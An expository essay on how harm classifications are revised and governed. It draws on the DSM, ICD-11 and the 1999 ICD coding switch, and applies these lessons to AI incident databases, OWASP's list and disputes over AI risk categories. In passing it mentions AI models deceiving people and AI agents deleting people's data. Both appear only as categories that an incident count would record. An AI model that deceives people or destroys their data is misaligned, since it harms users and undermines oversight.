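Merging two categories after a field trial makes them easier to apply but prevents direct comparison of next year's counts with last year's. Keeping the list fixed avoids this problem, but new kinds of case then pile up under "other", as Sidhu and colleagues observed of a taxonomy built around older AI techniques. Similarly, in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab argues that clinicians use "unspecified" diagnoses so often because the DSM has no name for much of the distress they see. Because the mix of cases under "other" changes over time, a count of them is of little use even if the category itself stays the same.

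Constantly changing a list of categories makes counts from different years hard to compare. If a database redefines "privacy" in 2027 and again in 2028, a rise in recorded privacy harms between 2026 and 2029 could come from more harm, either redefinition, or some combination of these. Revision therefore needs rules about what may change, how often, and how to measure the effect on the counts.

### Three ways to revise

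The American Psychiatric Association has mostly revised the DSM through whole new editions. It published the third edition in 1980, a revised version of it in 1987, a fourth edition in 1994 and a fifth in 2013. A new edition lets the association reorganise everything at once, but it also breaks many trends at once. The association split alcoholism into two disorders in 1980, moved the boundary between them in 1987 and merged them in 2013, so anyone tracing alcohol problems across those years has to allow for each change. Corrections can also take a long time, since the fifth edition came nineteen years after the fourth.

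The American Psychiatric Association can also amend an edition of its manual, the DSM, between major revisions, as it did in 2022 when it added prolonged grief disorder in a text revision of the fifth edition. It now proposes to make continuous revision the norm. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) introduced five papers from a committee planning the next manual. According to WBHM (2026), a public radio station, the next manual would be "a living document" online, with no strict timeline and perhaps a new name. Psychiatric Times reports that the committee wants to invite improvements in regular cycles and judge them by published criteria.

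Continuous revision would correct mistakes sooner, but small changes can add up. If each of ten updates raised the number of people diagnosed by 3%, the total would rise by 34%, although no single update would look important. The committee also suggests replacing "Statistical" in the manual's title with "Scientific", because collecting hospital and census statistics is no longer its main purpose. Some broken trends are acceptable in a manual for clinicians, but not in an AI incident database that people use to find out which harms are growing.

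The World Health Organization instead allows different kinds of change at different speeds. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* sets this schedule:

- **At any time:** additions to the index of terms.
- **Every year, or sometimes twice a year:** changes to detailed entries below the main reporting codes.
- **Every five years:** changes to the four- and five-character codes that countries use for international reporting.
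- **Every ten years:** changes to the rules for coding deaths and illnesses.

An update to the ICD may not change what a code means. If a concept is out of date, WHO retires the entry and creates another with a new code. It deletes entries that were mistakes but keeps obsolete ones, because they help people read and translate old records. Any change that would renumber existing codes has to wait for a new revision of the ICD. A new category can't go between two existing ones, so WHO adds it at the end of the group, just before "other".

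Anyone can propose a change by submitting about 500 words of explanation with published evidence and declaring any conflict of interest. A person who wants a new code should say how coders would record the case without it. If the change would affect statistics, they must also describe the likely effect. WHO collects proposals at the end of each February, expert groups comment in two rounds, and a committee considers them in October. The committee works by consensus, and WHO makes the final decision.

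This protects trends, but it is slow. *A round up of updates on ICD-11*, from the advocacy site Dx Revision Watch, reported in 2020 that hundreds of proposals were awaiting review. WHO had also just frozen the codes, so it would no longer consider moving a condition to a different chapter. Slides published in 2023 by NCVHS, which advises the US government on health statistics, reported that 17,300 proposals had been processed. But WHO's medical and scientific committee had made recommendations on only 56 that year, which was double its previous rate.

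A careful schedule also doesn't ensure that everyone uses the same version. The ICD-11 came into effect in January 2022, but WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* allows countries to keep using the ICD-10 for as long as necessary. Anyone comparing two countries may therefore have to account for differences between the versions, even when both figures are from the same year.

The ICD-11's approach is the best of the three for counting AI harms, but five years is too long to wait for a new reporting category. Galdon Clavell and colleagues estimate that AI agents became common in about eighteen months. WHO partly solves this problem with a chapter of provisional codes for new diseases of uncertain cause. The maintainers of an AI classification could similarly add a provisional category for a new kind of harm immediately, then decide at the next scheduled revision whether to keep it.

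### A fall in deaths that hardly happened

Between 1998 and 1999, recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia in the United States fell 30.7%, from 91,871 to 63,686. Nearly all of the fall came from a change in how the country classified deaths. At the start of 1999, it switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD).

*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) traced the drop in deaths attributed to pneumonia to a change in the rule for choosing the underlying cause. When a death certificate lists several conditions, only one counts as the underlying cause. Pneumonia often follows another illness, such as a stroke. The tenth ICD treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than the ninth did, so coders more often select the other illness.

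To measure the effect, the researchers took death certificates from 1996 that already had codes from the ninth ICD and coded them again under the tenth. They managed this for 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths. For each cause they then calculated a *comparability ratio*:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new version ÷ deaths under the old version

Both counts come from the same certificates, so a ratio other than 1 reflects a difference in coding, not in how people died. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6982. Multiplying the 91,871 deaths of 1998 by this ratio gives 64,144, the number expected if coders had used the new version that year. The fall from 64,144 to 63,686 is only 0.7%.

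The table shows some of the other ratios.

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of more conditions |
| Chronic and unspecified bronchitis | 0.3935 | Many deaths moved to another lung disease category |
| All chronic lower respiratory diseases | 1.0478 | The group gained deaths from pneumonia |
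| Cancer | 1.0068 | Gains and losses almost cancelled out |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 1.1949 | It now takes precedence over pneumonia, and septic shock moved in |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | "Alzheimer's-type dementia" moved in |

A ratio close to 1 doesn't prove that a category stayed the same. A substantial number of deaths were reclassified from pneumonia to cancer, while others were reclassified from cancer to HIV and to growths of uncertain behaviour. The cancer total hardly changed, even though many individual deaths were now in a different category.

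Broad categories can be much more stable than the narrow ones inside them. Reclassification removed about 60% of the deaths from the bronchitis category, but most of them moved to another category under the same heading, and the heading's total rose by about 5%. An AI database that often revises its narrow categories could still publish long-term trends for "physical injury" or "financial loss", as long as cases mostly move within those headings.

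Revisions change rankings more easily. When Anderson and colleagues ranked causes for the same year under both versions, Alzheimer's disease rose from outside the top ten to eighth. Suicide fell from ninth to tenth because other categories had grown or shrunk, even though coders classified almost every suicide the same way under both versions.

A comparability ratio can also go out of date. The deaths that moved into Alzheimer's disease came mostly from presenile dementia, a category that grew from 11,877 deaths in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998 under the old version. Anderson and colleagues estimated that a ratio based on 1998 deaths would be at least 1.69, compared with 1.55 for 1996. The CDC, the US public health agency, also cautions against applying whole-population ratios to separate age, race or sex groups, because the mix of causes may differ between them.

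Coding tools can distort a ratio too. Software did most of the recoding, and a software error caused part of the 17% fall in deaths attributed to viral hepatitis. The software also rejected more than 450,000 certificates, and staff coded only 13,703 of them by hand in time. The rejected certificates included those for deaths from rare causes and from complications of surgery. A team that recodes AI incidents with a language model should expect the same problems: mistakes that look like effects of the revision, and missing results for the most difficult cases.

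### The same calculation for AI incidents

Suppose an incident database requires two weeks of distress for "psychological harm" and its editors want to reduce this to one week. Before the change, coders classify a random sample of 200 past incidents under both definitions. They find 40 cases of psychological harm under the old definition and 52 under the new one, so the comparability ratio is 52 ÷ 40, or 1.30.

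The next year, coders using the new version count 65 cases. Dividing by 1.30 gives 50 on the old scale. If the previous year's count was also 50, there was no real growth, although a chart of the raw counts would show a 30% increase.

The estimate is less precise than it looks, especially if a revision removes cases as well as adding them. A shorter threshold can only add cases, so all 40 old cases stay and 12 join them, which gives a ratio of 1.30. The 95% margin of error for that ratio runs from about 1.12 to 1.51, so the 65 new cases correspond to between 43 and 58 on the old scale. If the editors also added an exclusion, and 22 cases joined while 10 left, the ratio would still be 1.30. But the margin would run from about 1.02 to 1.66, and the 65 cases could correspond to between 39 and 64. The editors should therefore publish how many cases joined and how many left, as well as the ratio.

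The same coders should apply both versions during the same period, half starting with the old version and half with the new. If the editors instead compared new labels with labels other people had chosen two years earlier, they would partly be measuring differences between the coders. Researchers have found disagreement on AI categories, so those differences could easily be as large as the effect of the revision.

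An entirely new category has no ratio, because its count under the old version is zero. The editors can instead publish which old categories its cases came from. If a new category for AI agents that delete people's data takes 12 incidents from "property damage" and 8 from "other", a reader can add the 12 back to continue the old trend for property damage.

Many AI databases are still small enough that their maintainers could recode every past incident instead of using ratios. The AI Incident Database had 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 export. At 20 minutes each, the time assumed for the field trial, one coder could reclassify all of them in about 500 hours. Ratios would still be needed for figures that others have already published and for incidents whose original news reports have disappeared.

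### How AI schemes have changed

The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes a dated history of its versions. The first, in August 2024, had about 770 risk categories from 43 documents. Updates added about 300 more in December 2024, about 600 in April 2025 and about 200 in December 2025. The December 2025 announcement names and describes each of the nine new documents.

The announcement is less useful for tracing individual entries. The rounded figures add up to about 1,870 categories, but the Repository's published total is 1,725. Rounding may explain some of the gap, and the editors may have merged or removed entries, but the version history includes no explanation. Adding documents also changes every percentage calculated from the Repository, even if no category changes. The share of entries on misinformation could fall between two versions because the new documents cover other subjects. Someone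 looking for a real change in what researchers discuss would have to compare documents by publication date.

The AI Incident Database changed what it records in 2022, two years after its launch. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that reports were accumulating in the review queue because they described a danger but no harmful event. At least nine concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, where nobody had yet documented a misidentification. The editors proposed a second tier, called "issues", for harms that had yet to occur or come to light, which is close to what the OECD calls hazards. Widening the definition of an incident instead would have raised the count without any new harm.

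McGregor and colleagues introduced variants for repeats of an incident, because classifying thousands of similar outputs one by one would overwhelm the editors. To keep old references working, they left each incident's number unchanged and identified a variant by adding a point and a second number. A paper that cited incident 505 before the change would still lead to the right case.

Variants could still affect the trend. If editors had entered some repeats as separate incidents before 2022 but filed similar ones as variants afterwards, the number of incidents would grow more slowly even if harmful events were as frequent as before. Applying the variant rule to the older incidents would show how large this effect was.

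OWASP revised its top-ten list differently in 2026. Lambros and Wilson, who helped lead the project, report that ten of the 20 candidates came from the 2025 list. Another six were new risks that the working group tracked but left off the published list. The last four were narrow risks, which the group folded into broader entries and counts there. The incident data keep separate labels for these four, so a researcher can calculate a broader entry's total with or without them.

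However, the data can't show how the revision changed the counts, because Lambros and Wilson's language models labelled the incidents only against the 2026 candidates, not the 2025 list. An incident now under one of the six new candidates might previously have gone under an existing entry or been out of scope.

The ranking method also changed. The 2025 order came from a practitioner vote, while the 2026 order weights the vote at 75% and incident data at 25%. "Excessive agency", which covers systems with more freedom to act than they need, is the only risk that clearly moved between the two lists, and the new formula could explain part of that move. Comparing the 2025 order with an order based only on the 2026 vote would show how much.

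OWASP's codes are also hard to keep stable because they double as ranks. In the 2025 list, prompt injection ranked first, as LLM01, and sensitive information disclosure ranked second. When the order changes, either the numbers no longer match the ranks or OWASP has to reassign some codes to different risks. If it reassigns them, a company that had labelled its incidents "LLM06" would have to record which year's list it had used.

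All three projects have published some explanation of their changes, and the AI Incident Database took particular care to keep old references working. None of these explanations includes a comparability ratio or the double coding needed to calculate one.

### Minimum rules for a revision

An AI harm classification can adopt most of the medical safeguards at a modest cost:

1. **Keep codes permanent.** Give each category a code that isn't a rank, and never change its meaning. A category with a new meaning gets a new code. Retired codes stay in the codebook with the date and the codes that replaced them.
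2. **Publish every change.** The log gives the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the expected effect on counts. It also covers changes to the rule for what counts as one incident, which can move totals more than any category.
3. **Set a calendar.** Editors can add examples and search terms at any time and change narrow categories once a year. They change the main published categories every two or three years, and counting rules less often.
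4. **Check "other" every year.** If at least 20 cases there describe a similar harm, open a provisional category with its own code. Decide at the next scheduled revision whether to keep it.
5. **Code records twice before switching.** Recode the whole database if possible. Otherwise use at least 200 random incidents, plus extra cases from rare categories. Publish the number of cases that joined and left each category, the ratio and its margin of error.
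6. **Change one thing at a time.** Don't introduce new categories and a new language model for coding in the same release. If this is unavoidable, run the old model on the new categories as well, so that readers can separate the two effects.
7. **Put the version number on every figure.** Mark the break on charts, and calculate a new ratio if the mix of cases changes substantially.
8. **Keep the evidence.** Store each incident's source reports and written account, so that later coders can reclassify it.

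## Who decides which harms get a category

Permanent codes and a revision calendar keep counts comparable, but someone still has to decide which categories to add or remove. People fight over these decisions because a category can bring money, impose a duty or assign blame. *Historical Roots of the PTSD Construct* (McFarlane and Kilpatrick, 2021) describes how Britain's Royal Air Force recorded a "lack of moral fibre", rather than a diagnosis, for airmen in the Second World War who could no longer fly because of a psychiatric disorder. They lost their rank and received a dishonourable discharge. A diagnosis could also have cost the government money, had it not decided in 1938 to rule out pensions for psychiatric injuries in future wars.

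### Homosexuality, 1973

The first DSM classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" and the second as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions mostly from patients seeking treatment, and sometimes from prisoners. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. American psychiatrists mostly ignored such research.

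Gay activists got the American Psychiatric Association's attention by disrupting its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the association began inviting them to speak. In 1972 John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, spoke alongside them as "Dr. H Anonymous", in disguise because he feared for his career.

Robert Spitzer chaired a subcommittee on the question. He compared the existing diagnoses and concluded that nearly all regularly involved distress or impaired social functioning, but homosexuality did not. Several committees accepted this reasoning, and the association's Board of Trustees removed the diagnosis in December 1973. Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a referendum, and in 1974 the members upheld the decision, with 58% of about 10,000 voters in favour.

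Opponents have complained ever since that a vote can't settle a scientific question. Drescher replies that the opponents themselves asked for the vote, and that members voted on whether to support the Board, not on the diagnosis itself. The second reply is weak, because a vote against the Board would presumably have restored the diagnosis.

Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, attribute the change to protests rather than to any single discovery. The protests got existing evidence considered, but that evidence could settle the matter only once the association had decided what a disorder was. A study of healthy gay men, for example, is highly relevant if a disorder has to involve distress or impairment, but irrelevant if any departure from heterosexuality counts as a disorder.

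The association also compromised by creating a new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people whose same-sex attractions distressed them and who wanted to change. Drescher notes that this legitimised conversion therapies and presumably allowed insurers to keep paying for them. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height had a disorder too. The diagnosis remained under another name until 1987.

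### Post-traumatic stress disorder, 1980

Vietnam veterans wanted a category added to the DSM, whose second edition had no diagnosis that fitted the symptoms many of them had developed years after coming home. Bar‐Haim (2026), in *The Traumatic Event in the Age of PTSD*, credits the antiwar psychiatrist Chaim Shatan with coining "post-Vietnam syndrome" in 1972.

Spitzer was sceptical because prominent researchers had told him no new diagnosis was necessary. According to McFarlane and Kilpatrick, he nevertheless set up a six-person committee and gave three seats to supporters of the diagnosis: Shatan, the psychiatrist Robert Lifton and Jack Smith, a combat veteran. Their job was to convince the others. The chair, Nancy Andreasen, had seen similar symptoms in patients with severe burns and thought a diagnosis for Vietnam veterans alone would be too narrow. The committee settled on post-traumatic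 stress disorder (PTSD), which also covered survivors of rape, disasters and torture.

The wider category gained more support, but it also dropped the explicit link to the Vietnam War. Bar‐Haim cites the argument that this made the concept less political. Even so, the PTSD diagnosis moved blame from the patient to the event. Earlier doctors had often blamed lasting symptoms on a weak personality or a wish for compensation.

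*For PTSD Care, It's a Long Way From Vietnam to Iraq* reports that a DSM committee accepted a description of PTSD in January 1978, which helped pass a disputed bill to fund counselling for Vietnam veterans. The first centres opened in 1979, a year before the manual came out. *Vets' PTSD Claims Trigger Study of Diagnostic Criteria*, in Psychiatric News, reports that a later rise in veterans' claims prompted a study of the criteria, and that the American Psychiatric Association's research director warned the Department of Veterans Affairs against creating its own diagnosis "purely for financial reasons".

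The evidence for PTSD came mostly after it became an official diagnosis. The Institute of Medicine's *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2006) acknowledges that the diagnosis entered the DSM based on clinicians' informal experience with veterans and Holocaust survivors. Later research found similar core symptoms in very different populations. For example, after terrorist bombings in the United States and Kenya, about 30% of the men and 50% of the women directly exposed had PTSD in both countries. In 2006 there was still no laboratory test for it. A category created through a campaign can turn out to be sound, so knowing who lobbied for it is not enough to judge it.

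### Grief and depression, 2013

The DSM's fifth edition removed the exclusion for depression in the two months after a death. The group responsible argued that such depression looked like any other and responded to the same treatment, according to Psychiatric News' *APA Responds to N.Y. Times Article on Proposed DSM Change* (2012).

Critics of the new manual included Spitzer and Allen Frances, who had led the fourth edition. *Toward psychiatry as a 'human' science of mind* reports Frances's objection that the change would confuse mourning with depression. *Perception of depressive symptoms by the Sardinian public* recounts that Jerome Wakefield and Michael First reanalysed the studies supporters relied on and concluded that these did not justify the change.

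Pies (2014), a psychiatrist who defended the change, concedes that some surveys found a lower risk of recurrence after bereavement-related depression, but objects that the groups in those surveys were not matched for severity. He prefers a study of young people that compared 42 who became depressed within two months of a parent's death, 30 who became depressed at least a year after a parent's death, and 30 who were depressed but had not lost a parent. The three groups had similar severity, duration and recurrence, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a real difference.

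Pies also points out that only 0.5% of people in a large American survey had depression that the old rule would have excluded, but half a percent of American adults is more than a million people.

Better studies could narrow this disagreement without ending it. Pies worries most about missing a depression that leads to suicide, while the critics worry more about doctors diagnosing and medicating ordinary grief. Researchers can estimate how often each mistake happens, but not how many of one are worth accepting to avoid the other. *The Bereavement Exclusion Debate in the DSM-5*, a history based partly on interviews with participants in the debate, found that they disagreed about values and the nature of disorder as well as about which studies mattered. WHO made the opposite choice, and the ICD-11 still excludes depression that bereavement explains better, according to *Mental, behavioral and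 neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* (Stein, Szatmari and colleagues, 2020).

### Gender incongruence, 2019

Deleting homosexuality from the manual did not deprive gay people of any treatment they needed. Many transgender people, however, want hormones or surgery, which health services and insurers often won't pay for without a diagnostic code. The ICD-11, which WHO's member states approved in 2019, kept a category called gender incongruence but moved it from the chapter on mental disorders to a new one on sexual health.

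In 2016, Rebeca Robles and colleagues published one of the studies behind the move, based on interviews with 250 transgender people in Mexico City. Social rejection and violence predicted their distress better than gender incongruence did. Some activists still object to any diagnosis. But the case shows that deciding whether a category exists is separate from deciding which heading it belongs under, and that changing the heading can reduce stigma without cutting off care.

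### Who paid the experts

A broader diagnosis can enlarge the market for a drug, so critics of the DSM have examined the finances of the people who write it. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) found that 69% of the task force for the fifth edition reported ties to drug companies, up from 57% for the fourth. Among the panels that wrote the criteria, the figures were 67% for mood disorders, 83% for psychotic disorders and 100% for sleep disorders, though the sleep panel had only seven members.

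The association had since introduced compulsory disclosure, but its policy had large gaps. Panel members could receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug company shares. They did not have to state amounts or declare unrestricted research grants. None of them listed membership of a speakers' bureau, through which a company pays experts to give talks about its products. In other sources, Cosgrove and Krimsky found that 15% of the 141 members had disclosed serving on such a bureau or on a company's advisory board.

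The problem continued with the 2022 text revision of the DSM-5. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis, Diianni and colleagues searched a federal payments database for 92 US physicians who had worked on the revision. They found that 55 of them (60%) had received industry money between 2016 and 2019, $14.2 million in total.

None of this shows that a payment changed a diagnosis. Companies and the people who write manuals both seek out leading experts, so some overlap is likely even if nobody is biased. Neither study compared what members with and without ties proposed, which would be a stronger test. In *DSM-5-TR Panel Members Received $14M in Undisclosed Industry Funding*, Frances told MDedge that money was a much smaller problem than experts' attachment to their own diagnoses, which he said they always want to expand. AI harm classifications have both problems,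 since many of the people who know most about a harm work for developers, take their grants or have built a career on warning about it.

### How categories change what they classify

Disputes over which harms get a category are easiest to win before a classification is in wide use. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe classifications as infrastructure. A classification gets built into forms, software and budgets, and most people stop noticing it until it fails them. One of their examples is a list of nursing tasks. Listing a task made the work visible, so hospitals could pay for it and researchers could study it, but it also gave managers a way to monitor nurses.

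Adler and Tennis (2013) note in *Toward a Taxonomy of Harm* that the standard library subject headings include "Women accountants" but not "Male accountants". Such a heading can mark women as exceptions even if nobody intends harm. In AI, the version of CSET's framework made for the AI Incident Database left out most psychological harm. If insurers and regulators had built their forms around it, adding the category later would have meant changing those forms too.

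The philosopher Ian Hacking described a further complication, the "looping effect". People who learn they belong to a category may start to see themselves differently and act differently, until the category no longer fits and experts have to revise it. His best-known case is multiple personality, which went from a rarity to thousands of diagnoses within about two decades, as patients and therapists learned what to look for. Hacking did not think the patients were faking. In another example, gay activists organised around a label that doctors had used against them and then got the diagnosis removed.

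If health authorities gave "AI psychosis" a code, recorded cases would probably rise as patients and doctors learned the term, even if no more people fell ill. A comparability ratio would not reveal this, because the records used to calculate it would predate the term. Companies also respond to categories, but more deliberately. If a law requires them to report a model's behaviour only when it is deceptive, they have an incentive to call deception an error.

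### Four disputes over AI categories

In November 2024, the first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed large-scale discrimination among its main systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a secondary list of risks for companies to consider. It is not among the four risks that signatories to the final code must always assess.

Both sides can cite the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a crude hiring filter can discriminate without them. But the definition also covers effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and thousands of products may be built on one biased model. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the narrower list.

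In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its voluntary risk management framework. The stated reasons were to protect free speech and to keep "social engineering agendas" out of AI. A government that defines misinformation can pressure companies to suppress lawful opinions. But a model that gives voters the wrong election date harms them whatever the error is called, and companies that stop recording such errors will not know whether the errors are becoming more common. Both sides might accept a narrower category, such as "false information about how to vote".

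OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o as borderline "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. It required tracked risks to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

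A reasonable case for this is that persuasion usually does its damage gradually and through many people, so a test before release may be the wrong tool. But the last condition makes it hard for any gradual harm to qualify, and the company that chose the condition also sells the chatbots. Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. OpenAI has also signed the EU code, where harmful manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, so it still has to assess that risk despite dropping the category from its own list.

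Some researchers argue that attention to human extinction distracts from people whom AI is already hurting. Others reply that a catastrophe could be irreversible, so waiting for incidents would be reckless. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms. Funders and legislators might still behave differently. A classification can include both kinds of harm, but ranking them together requires weighing a recorded injury against a disaster that may never happen.

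Few lists mention the welfare of AI systems. The usual definitions of harm cover people, property and the environment, so a mistreated AI system could count at most as damaged property. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI systems in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that there was no evidence of consciousness in AI, and that treating systems as conscious would encourage delusions and draw concern away from people.

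### What evidence can settle

Most of these disputes combine a question that research could answer with one that it could not.

| Dispute | Research could show | People would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Depression after a death | Whether it takes a different course from other depression | Whether a missed depression is worse than a diagnosis of ordinary grief |
| Discrimination in the EU code | Whether more capable models spread bias further | Whether a code about extreme risks should cover common violations of rights |
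| NIST's three topics | How often models give false information or treat groups differently | Whether a government agency should list these as risks |
| Persuasion at OpenAI | How much a model changes people's beliefs, and for how long | Whether gradual harms deserve the same scrutiny before release |
| AI welfare | Which systems have features that theories link to consciousness | How much weight to give a small chance of suffering |

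One way to tell a factual disagreement from a disagreement about values is to ask each side, before any study begins, which result would change its mind. If both can name one, the study is worth funding. If neither can, the maintainers face a choice of values and should make it openly instead of waiting for more data.

### Procedures that have helped

The DSM's history suggests that people outside the committee should see a proposal and the reasons for it while they can still object. *Debating DSM-5* recounts that psychiatrists had complained of decisions "behind closed doors" before the American Psychiatric Association put draft criteria for the fifth edition online in February 2010. The association dropped some of the proposed changes in response to the criticism that followed.

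A codebook has to give the real reasons for its decisions. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) reports that Spitzer said he required five symptoms for depression because four seemed too few and six too many. It also reports that the DSM's 12-month threshold for prolonged grief disorder was set higher than research supported, to avoid a public backlash. Guesses and concessions are sometimes unavoidable, but a codebook should identify them so that nobody mistakes them for findings.

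The record should also include dissent. *Robert Spitzer's legacy* (Tyrer, 2018) describes meetings at which Spitzer kept experts talking until they agreed, sometimes out of fatigue. A split vote with a written dissent would have been more informative.

Declaring interests is necessary but may not be enough. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?*, a 2012 editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, pointed to evidence that disclosure can make bias worse. Cosgrove and Krimsky propose that experts with industry ties should advise a panel only when it can't find independent ones, and should have no vote. That would suit AI, because a developer's engineers may be the only people who understand its logs. Given Frances's warning, the same rule should apply to whoever proposed the category.

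Affected people need committee seats with real influence, as the veterans' advocates had on Andreasen's committee. The advocates held half the votes but still had to persuade the other members, and the discussion changed their proposal. A committee on psychological harm from chatbots could include both bereaved parents and people who have found chatbots helpful, since the two groups may want different thresholds.

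The losing side also needs a way to appeal. The 1974 referendum provided one, but most of the 10,000 voters had probably not studied the evidence. A small panel that took no part in the original decision would do better. It could send a decision back if the committee had ignored evidence or broken its own rules, but it would not write categories itself.

When the evidence is thin, a provisional category can postpone the final decision without discarding the cases. The DSM's fifth edition listed a grief disorder in an appendix for further study, and the American Psychiatric Association made a version of it official in 2022. The association did not make another candidate, suicidal behaviour disorder, official. *DSM-5 suicidal behavior disorder* gives the association's reasons, including that suicidality is a behaviour with many causes rather than a disorder, and that a label based on one past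 event could increase stigma.

Waiting to adopt a category can do harm. *Prolonged grief* warned that clinicians would not consider a diagnosis in an appendix to be real, so patients might go unrecognised or be treated only for depression. This is another reason to give a provisional AI category its own code from the start. For AI welfare, a database could record cases in which a company's own assessment found signs of possible distress in a model, and keep them out of the totals for harm to people. The editors would publish in advance what evidence would lead them to adopt or drop the category.

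## Who would maintain a shared classification, and why anyone would use it

Committees, appeals and provisional categories only help if somebody maintains them. A shared classification of AI harms needs an owner with the authority to change it, funding that lasts longer than a research grant, and users who would lose something by abandoning it. The American psychiatric manual of 1918 had an official owner, but most psychiatrists lost nothing by ignoring it.

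### What holds the ICD in place

Countries belong to the ICD system by default, because WHO's member states can adopt regulations that bind every country except those that object by a deadline. The Nomenclature Regulations (WHO, 1967) give a country six months to reject or qualify the rules, and another six months for each new revision of the ICD, after which an objection has no effect.

The Regulations require countries that compile statistics on death and illness to use the current ICD. Countries must also publish causes of death every year and adopt a death certificate that clearly shows the underlying cause. The certificate matters as much as the classification because it supplies the ICD's most important data. People would fill it in even if nobody wanted statistics, because families need one for a burial or an inheritance.

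But the Regulations contain no penalty for ignoring them, and countries have been slow to adopt the newest version, the ICD-11. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries, about two-thirds of WHO's members, "at various stages of implementation" more than four years after it took effect. Some of them may have only started planning. WHO's online service had processed 70,000 death certificates in the previous three months, roughly half a percent of the world's deaths in that time, although many countries use other software.

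Billing does more than the Regulations to keep the ICD in use. American hospitals kept billing with a version of the ninth revision until October 2015, although in 1999 the country had switched to the tenth for recording deaths. Insurers reject claims without a valid code, so no hospital could leave the system on its own, and none could move to the new version until the government made everyone switch on the same day.

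WHO also makes it easy to keep using the ICD. The ICD-11 is free for everyone, including software companies, under a licence that allows copying but not the distribution of altered versions. A network of experts trains coders, reviews translations and helps countries map old codes to new ones. NCVHS's *WHO Family of International Classifications (FIC) Network*, a set of slides from 2023, lists about 300 experts from some 70 countries. By May 2026 WHO had processed more than 18,000 proposed changes from contributors in 99 countries. A doctor who dislikes a category can propose a change, which makes it less tempting to write a rival list.

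### A manual that a professional society sells

The American Psychiatric Association owns the copyright to the DSM and sells the manual. The association reportedly spent about $25 million on the fifth edition, and it relies on sales to recover such costs. This income doesn't depend on any government, but it gives the association a financial reason to publish new editions.

No treaty requires anyone to use the DSM. American insurers want ICD codes, and the DSM's publisher prints these beside its diagnoses, so a psychiatrist can diagnose with the DSM and bill with ICD codes. Researchers long used DSM criteria because funders and journals expected them, and because results based on other criteria were hard to compare with earlier studies. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the US Supreme Court relied partly on the DSM's fifth edition when it ruled that Texas had used outdated standards to decide whether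 a prisoner was too intellectually disabled to execute.

If other institutions build a classification into their decisions, it can therefore become hard to avoid even without an official mandate. But psychiatrists belong to a licensed profession with shared training, journals and a society that can publish a manual. The people who record AI harms include journalists, engineers, lawyers and volunteers, who share no professional body.

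### Numbering software flaws without classifying them

In the 1990s, people who protected computer networks had a similar problem to people who now compare AI databases. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes an attempt to combine several security tools at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government. One database called a flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files, "nfs-guess". Another product called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and an official advisory covered it together with other flaws. One tool had 13 tests for NFS, one database had 20 entries and another had 4, and nobody could tell from these figures how many flaws there were.

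Mann and Christey proposed a list that became the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE). Each flaw would get a unique name and a description that distinguished it from the others. They left out everything else, because they doubted that security experts could agree even on how to record which operating systems a flaw affected. One participant in an early email thread, *The nomenclature process in other fields* (CVE Program, 1999), wrote that "a taxonomy is more than we want to do".

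Other organisations classify the flaws. NIST imports new CVE records into its database, typically within an hour, and later adds a severity score, the type of weakness and the products affected. Since 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has added its own assessments in a separate part of each record, where it can't alter what the original author wrote. Two organisations can disagree about how serious a flaw is and still know they are referring to the same one.

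MITRE at first assigned nearly all CVE numbers for software flaws itself and fell behind. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), a 2016 reform made software companies and other partners publish records for flaws in their own areas. The number of partners grew from 24 in 2016 to 408 by September 2024, when they were producing 84% of the records. Backup organisations number the flaws that no partner covers. An AI scheme would need a strong backup too, because a company that numbers its own incidents has a reason to find few of them.

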